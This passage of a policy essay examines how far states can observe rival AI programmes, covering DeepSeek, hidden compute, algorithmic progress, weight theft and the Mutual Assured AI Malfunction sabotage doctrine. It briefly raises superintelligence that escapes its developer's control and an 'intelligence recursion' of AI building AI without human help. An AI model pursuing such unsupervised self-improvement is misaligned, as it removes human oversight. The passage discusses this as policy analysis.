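Some of these signs were more useful than others. Many Chinese start-ups had an ambitious mission and a large office, but most never shocked anybody, so an analyst who warned about each of them would have given many false warnings. Hangzhou's subsidies narrowed the search to one city but not to one company. SemiAnalysis's articles and DeepSeek's own models were much stronger evidence. Anyone could download and test the models, and V3 had been available for almost four weeks when R1 came out.

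An analyst using only open sources could therefore have seen that DeepSeek was a serious competitor and, from December, how good its work was. The analyst probably could not have predicted when R1 would appear or how investors would react. Accounts differ on how surprised the experts were. Langan Riekhof and Lin thought most AI researchers were not shocked, but The Cipher Brief says many leading American developers were surprised. Perhaps researchers had expected a good Chinese model, but company leaders were surprised that it was so cheap.

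The article blames the agencies' priorities and habits more than a lack of secret information. They put most of their effort into traditional threats and little into foreign technology companies. Before consulting an American AI company, an intelligence analyst had to get through a lengthy approval process, because the agencies treated such a conversation as intelligence collection. The article recommends easing those rules and publishing a yearly assessment of important technologies.

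Qian thinks the surprise left American officials with a lasting fear that benchmarks miss some secret Chinese advantage. Tests have shown Chinese models months behind ever since, but people in Washington still talk as though China were about to overtake the United States. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. No benchmark can rule out a secret model, but anyone who suspects one should be able to say where its compute would come from, since Chinese developers are so short of advanced chips.

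### A report of a crash programme

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has tested how people might respond if intelligence agencies reported such a secret effort. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants acted as senior advisers to the president. They first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. In the second round, a leading American company told them that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

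The participants had to decide how much to believe each claim. The intelligence report described a plan, and a government may plan to build something in a year and be unable to do it. The American company had an interest in being believed, since it was asking for help. The participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, at home as well as abroad.

Outside monitoring could have helped with the Chinese plan. At mid-2025 prices, $200 billion would buy more than six million H100 chips. If only a tenth of the money went on chips, it would still buy about 640,000, over six times as many as in the largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten thought outsiders might miss. The largest data centres take more than a year to build, so a programme with a 12-month deadline would have to rely mainly on sites that already existed or were under construction, and analysts could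 look for those.

The participants all received the same intelligence report, but their advice depended heavily on what they already believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures and making a crisis with China more likely. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The report could not establish how much time they had, because that depended on what they thought would happen once someone built AGI.

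## Where the comparison with fleets and arsenals breaks down

An optimist about watching AI can argue from the Cold War:

1. Rivals watched each other's fleets and missiles well enough to live with them.
2. Advanced AI also needs large plant that outsiders can see.
3. Therefore rivals can watch each other's AI well enough to live with it.

History supports the claim about fleets and missiles only in part. American analysts forecast up to 50 times as many Soviet missile launchers as there turned out to be, and they badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. Neither mistake led to a war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, attributes the nuclear peace to guaranteed retaliation. Each superpower could strike back after any attack, so a bad miscount of the other's missiles would not expose it to defeat.

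AI may leave less room for such mistakes. Daley notes that some arms control agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality and mutual vulnerability. A country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept either. The political scientist James Fearon gives the best reply in a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that no government could trust an AI-designed plan to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, because it could never rehearse the attack and the rival could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If he is right, governments can misjudge each other's AI and survive. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe and might attack a rival's AI projects out of unfounded fear.

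The claim about visible plant is true of the largest training runs today, but the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, still rejects the comparison with arsenals. It argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and skilled people (NIPP, 2026). This is a better objection to a treaty than to observation, since outsiders can watch all three inputs to some extent. AI differs from ships and missiles in six ways that affect how much outsiders can learn from these inputs.

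### Copying a model

A navy with 20 submarines has 20 until it builds or loses one. A developer with one model can have a thousand copies by the evening. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, which fits on a memory card. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, a copy takes

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

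or a little over two hours.

A state can prove that it has destroyed a weapon, but a developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Under START, the United States cut up old B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for satellites to photograph. Ordinary training produces many copies of a model, because developers spread the work over thousands of chips and save the weights at intervals. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments should stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model, so containing it would mean controlling even very small clusters.

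On the other hand, a stolen model still needs chips to run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a country's power to depend on both how many chips it has and how capable its AI is. A state that steals a model but owns few chips could not run millions of copies to do its research, so an observer can still learn something by counting chips. A low count is much less reassuring for tasks that a few copies could do, such as finding a flaw in the software of a power grid.

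### How fast a hidden project could shrink

Compute predicts capability only loosely, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less of it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, and training always takes equally long, then a project that needs *N*₀ chips today will need only *N*₁ after

*t* = log(*N*₀ / *N*₁) / log *r* years.

A common estimate is that the computing power needed for a given task falls about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources close to that figure, with halving times of six to eight months. At that rate, a task that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today will need 10,000 after about 2.1 years, near the smallest number that outsiders can reliably detect.

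Recent estimates of yearly algorithmic progress vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found two- to sixfold. The highest estimate here, sixtyfold, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reached that figure partly by giving subjective weights to different levels of capability.

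| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Time from 100,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Low end for Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | The common estimate | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| Sixtyfold | MIRI's high estimate | 7 months |

A hidden project can also run for longer. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for three months. It would take 30 months on 10,000 chips. If the state first waits a year while methods improve threefold, the run will take ten months, and the state will finish 22 months from now. A patient state could therefore succeed sooner than the table implies, without using more than 10,000 chips.

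Ho is suspicious of the fast estimates. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would mean about a millionfold gain, yet their designs are not very different. He thinks better training data explains much of the gain. Some of it may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. As Ho describes the results, the transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the older design in a small experiment, but only a twenty-sixth as much in one 30 times larger. If most progress depends on scale in this way, a state confined to small clusters would benefit less from it.

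That finding is more reassuring about a handful of chips than about 10,000. The experiments were tiny, and the researchers extrapolated from them to runs of 10²³ operations, about 100,000 times larger. At typical efficiency, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, 300 times more than those extrapolated runs. A hidden project of that size would be big enough to benefit from methods that work best at scale.

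A better reply is that the calculation holds the capability fixed while the leaders keep advancing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the leaders would be using about 29 times as much compute as today when the hidden project reached today's level in 2.1 years. This is some comfort to a government that mainly fears being overtaken, but not to one that fears what a model of today's level could do in the wrong hands, because that level keeps getting easier to reach.

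### Success without an explosion

In 1949 the United States found radioactive dust on a paper filter and learned that the Soviet Union had a working bomb. No comparable event marks the completion of a dangerous AI model, and even its developer may not know what it can do. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) points out that developers have been unable to predict how well their next model will find software flaws, and that engineers can improve a finished model with more training or better tools. *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor an observable one.

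Companies tend to publicise their successes. Mazarr also expects progress to come in many small steps and to reach some fields much sooner than others, so an observer who misses one step would probably notice the next. This reasoning applies better to models on sale than to models a developer keeps for its own research.

A developer's own research could also leave an observer too little time to respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. Suppose this takes 12 months to produce something dangerous, and a rival needs three months to respond. If the rival notices by the end of the second month, it has seven months to decide. If the process takes three weeks, even detection on the first day comes too late. Navies rarely faced this problem, because a fleet takes much longer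 than that to build. A data centre also takes many months to build, but a developer can install better software in an existing one without any change that a satellite could see.

Nobody knows how fast such a process would be. Abecassis notes that some people think it could move too fast for any response. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report arguing that even millions of automated researchers would be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and recombining it. If that is right, outsiders would have longer to notice, but they would still have to do so before the developer finished. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden training run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

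### Mixed uses and private owners

A destroyer belongs to a navy and has few civilian uses, but Daley describes how the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking one training run might need to see how the chips are connected and how busy they are, and would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its compute in a war. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Under their earlier scheme, AI is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones.

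They suggest making military and civilian uses of AI easier to tell apart. Leading states and companies would form a cartel that required military AI to carry verifiable marks or run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets. This would help an observer check systems that a state admits are military, but a state that wanted to cheat could leave off the marks.

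Private ownership also makes intentions harder to judge. Sarah Kreps, in her paper in the collection, writes that companies have timetables and motives that can differ from their government's, so a rival may mistake a commercial decision for national policy. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, add that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states can write rules for them. Private companies do make the observer's work easier in one respect. Unlike Soviet dockyards, they advertise, recruit, apply for permits and sell their models to the public.

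### When seeing a method means having it

Spying on an AI project can give the spy the capability being assessed, whereas photographing a submarine does not. A spy who copies a model's weights to find out how good it is has acquired the model. A spy who learns of a better training method may have acquired that too, since some improvements take only a few sentences to explain.

Nuclear spying had some of the same effect. Soviet agents passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed its design. But the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which took years. A state that already has enough chips could use stolen model weights the same day.

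Governments are aware of the temptation to steal AI models. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that China could very probably already steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft might keep the two countries close in AI capability. A defender of *Superintelligence Strategy* commented on their article that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it shrinks the leader's advantage. A developer that catches an intruder therefore cannot tell whether the intruder came to measure the model or steal it, and has good reason to keep out both kinds of intruder.

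### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

These differences matter most when a government intends to act on what it observes. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments prepare to do so. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might dominate every other state or lose control of it. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect those rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

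They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a rival could choose from a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. spying on a developer's staff, devices and internal messages;
2. secretly stealing weights, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often;
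3. openly attacking data centres or their power plants by computer;
4. bombing them;
5. attacking more widely, including targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the current situation, because large AI projects are so exposed. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A saboteur could also make an attack look like an ordinary failure in a training run.

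To keep the standoff stable, they want rivals to agree in advance what each action would mean, build data centres far from cities and let one another inspect them. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. Similar openness could let a rival see which data centres only serve consumers and spare them.

Observation is harder under MAIM than under MAD. Under MAD, a government has to detect missiles in flight, which satellites and radar can do within minutes, but under MAIM it has to judge from outside whether an unfinished project will become dangerous.

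### Four objections about observation

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can do this. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gives four reasons.

- Chips and data centres are unreliable proxies. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, as DeepSeek's success suggested.
- A breakthrough may come too fast for spies to report it and leaders to respond.
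- Development is spread over many places. At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, some at several sites, and a rival would have to watch them all.
- Spying can itself provoke a crisis, and the same access lets a spy steal the technology.

He describes two errors that could follow. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and order an attack. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing.

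If leaders think a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, they may attack on very weak evidence. Let *F* be the cost of attacking a harmless project, *M* the cost of letting a dangerous one succeed, and *p* the probability that the project is dangerous. Leaving aside the cost of a justified attack, and assuming that attacks work, a government that only compares expected costs will attack when

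*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If *M* is 20 times *F*, the threshold is about 5 per cent, and a government that attacked at that level would be wrong about 20 times out of 21. In the earlier example, a search that detects 70 per cent of hidden programmes found nothing, and there was still a 7 per cent chance that a programme existed. Because 7 per cent is above the threshold, this government would attack even though the search had found nothing.

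Real leaders would also weigh the risk of retaliation, which greatly raises *F*. But the formula shows why Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Better sensors would help only if they brought the remaining doubt below the threshold, which falls as leaders become more afraid.

### Where to draw the red line

A deterrent threat normally needs a red line, an act that will trigger the response. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. He thinks MAIM fails here. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, but a rival that had reached that point might be very close to superintelligence. A model that writes software well can also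 do much of the work of AI research, so even an honest developer might find it hard to say when it had crossed the line.

Wildeford and Delaney make the same point by comparison with MAD. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to seem worth a war, a method known as salami slicing. Mazarr also expects small steps but thinks they would be stabilising, because no single one would bring a decisive advantage. Both views may be right, since gradual progress would make a sudden attack less tempting and a red line harder to enforce.

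Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot make a precise threat until it knows which projects are dangerous, and it needs inspections to find that out. It would also have to find out whether its sabotage had worked, since a developer can restore an earlier saved copy of the model. In the exercises Abecassis took part in, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

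He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see both far more easily than they can see automated research. A serious drawback is that such a line would also prevent a great deal of harmless AI.

CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the CNAS report treats sabotage and cyberattack as possible responses and bombing as the last and most dangerous one. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI.

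### The reply: any race would be dangerous

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A frightened government might attack even without a written doctrine. They say that an intelligence recursion would take months to years by most projections, which would give rivals time to act. They also say that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily underground.

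They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a vague red line works best when everyone can see that it has been crossed, as they can when the power fails. A laboratory's switch to automated research might not be so obvious.

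The reply to the charge of circularity is better. States can begin with what they learn from spying, use the threat of sabotage to bargain for more openness, and make their threats more exact as they learn more. The superpowers similarly relied on their own satellites in the 1970s and added inspections later, although they did not have to threaten each other's satellites or factories to reach that point.

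Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger does not begin with MAIM, but a policy of sabotage could still make it worse, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its AI projects. Mueller lists concealment and deception among the usual defences against such attacks, and Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a state that hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate as belligerent, but it might only be afraid. If so, the threat of sabotage would hinder the monitoring that MAIM depends on.

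Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the bombing of June 2025 left outsiders knowing less about Iran's uranium than before.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improves its intelligence, keeps up in AI and makes its society harder to damage. He admits that neither would fully trust the promise. His plan needs good observation too, but a mistaken report would be less likely to start a war.

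### Daley's feedback loop

Daley considers a milder bargain, in which the United States and China could keep developing AI without limits but would declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began. Each would then get some warning of what the other was doing. He argues that even this could fail, because three familiar problems make one another worse.

1. A state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts access.
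2. Restricted access leaves doubt about whether the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use the doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the watched state more afraid of spying.

Coe and Vaynman had already explained why access thorough enough to expose cheating may reveal too much for states to grant it. Daley also considers domestic politics and the effect of AI itself. Someone could combine even a narrow record of chip use with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity data to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. Future AI might extract more from the stored records. Better analysis would therefore help catch cheats but also make states less willing to hand over data. As compute requirements fell, the parties would also have to keep revisiting how large a run they must declare.

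Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to use instruments that would report only whether a state was complying, and to let that state check what they had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but they have not shown that they can do so against a determined government. Hendrycks and his co-authors have a similar idea, in which an AI inspector would examine a developer's code on site and report only a verdict. Daley also wants joint tests of monitoring methods before negotiations begin, so that opponents cannot present every imaginable form of cheating as a fatal flaw. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

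The loop is a risk but not a certainty. The United States and the Soviet Union escaped a similar loop with their 1987 missile treaty, partly because a missile has a fixed size. A limit on compute is not tied to anything as stable, because the same number of operations produces a better model every year. The loop cannot stop outside observers from watching, since they do not need the watched state's consent, but it makes governments more likely to have little besides outside observation to rely on.

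### What still carries over

Cueing works for AI much as it did at sea, as Epoch AI's search for data centres shows. But the search identifies only a building or a company, so analysts need separate evidence of what the model can do.

Combining different sources still helps too. Barnett suggests monitoring military sites that inspectors may not enter through satellite pictures, analysis of power supplies, and supply records. He also notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might find it hard to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Recruitment will become a weaker sign of such a programme if AI takes over most of the research.

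Some new sources of information have no naval equivalent. In July 2026 Epoch AI studied contributions to OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, to see whether AI was speeding up the work. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2 to 8 per cent in a year. An observer could use such a measure to follow how far research has been automated, at least where developers work in the open. CNAS recommends that the United States track key performance thresholds as well as inputs.

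Choke points in supply may be the most useful part of the comparison. Almost every advanced chip comes from a few factories, so Barnett thinks it is much easier to record new chips than to find those already sold. He wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated by controlling exports of chip-making machines, and to encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.

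The gap between Greenland and Britain stopped being useful for tracking Soviet submarines when they no longer had to pass through it. AI developers can similarly avoid detection through chip factory records by using chips that left before anyone kept records, or by needing fewer chips. As AI development requires fewer chips, the unrecorded ones can do more, so each year's delay in starting the records makes those chips more important.
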